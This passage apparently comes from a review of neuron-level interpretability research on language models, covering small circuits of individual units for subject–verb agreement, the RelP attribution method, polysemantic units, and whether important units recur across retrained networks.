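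Similar wording within a domain might explain some of the overlap, since the physical tasks mention objects and the social tasks mention people. Han and colleagues checked this with direct controls for similarity of meaning and with GPT-2, which performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the language tasks separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. This suggests that the finer division depends on being able to solve the tasks. GPT-2 is an imperfect control, though, because attribution scores may be mostly noise when a model has no working method for reaching the answer.

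### Small circuits made of ordinary units

If small groups of units can control a behaviour, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to find them. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by attribution on 300 sentence pairs, built circuits from the highest-ranked units, and measured the circuits' faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types.

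Earlier comparisons often used the output of a block of hidden units, after the outgoing weights had mixed the activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately but not on the mixed outputs.

RelP, a better attribution method, closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the current input when tracing influence backwards, but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. With RelP, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A unit used at two positions in a sentence counts as two, so the number of distinct units may be lower. Other small groups of units took part in a two-step task, naming the capital of the state that contains a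 given city. Changing the activations of units that represented the state changed the model's answer.

Shilov and colleagues summarise further evidence. Feucht and colleagues found 28 units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses both to add numbers and to answer questions about hours, weekdays and months. *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (November 2026), by Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, reports sparse computation by units in the larger model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gives short descriptions that predict when units are strongly active.

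The units in a small circuit may still be polysemantic, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues warn in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024). A unit could be essential for choosing "are" in Arora and colleagues' sentences and do something unrelated when the model processes a computer program. Arora and colleagues' results show that units are a good basis for finding what controls a particular behaviour, but not that each unit has only one job.

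### Removing units from more than one network

Researchers have rarely repeated these interventions on retrained networks. An early exception is *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), which followed up the discovery of units for number agreement in an LSTM. In the original English network, removing a single unit could reduce accuracy to chance. The researchers trained 19 more networks with the same settings and removed each unit in turn. All of the networks had at least one unit whose removal significantly reduced accuracy, but removing a single unit did not reduce it to chance in any of the new ones.

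An important agreement unit therefore seems to recur, but networks differ in how much they depend on it. The original network was an extreme case, so studying it alone would have overstated how much such networks rely on one unit. The others may have spread agreement over several units, as Llama does with "an".

For large language models, the closest evidence of recurrence is the agreement among Han and colleagues' six models from four families. The researchers ranked pairs of tasks by how many important units they shared and compared the models' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between models was 0.70, or 0.59 when the researchers ranked the pairs by the damage from replacing units. Tasks that share units in one model thus tend to share units in another. These relations between groups can recur even if the groups differ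 in size and their units have no counterparts in other models. The models differ in architecture and training data as well as in their seeds, so the comparison does not show how much would change if only the seed did.
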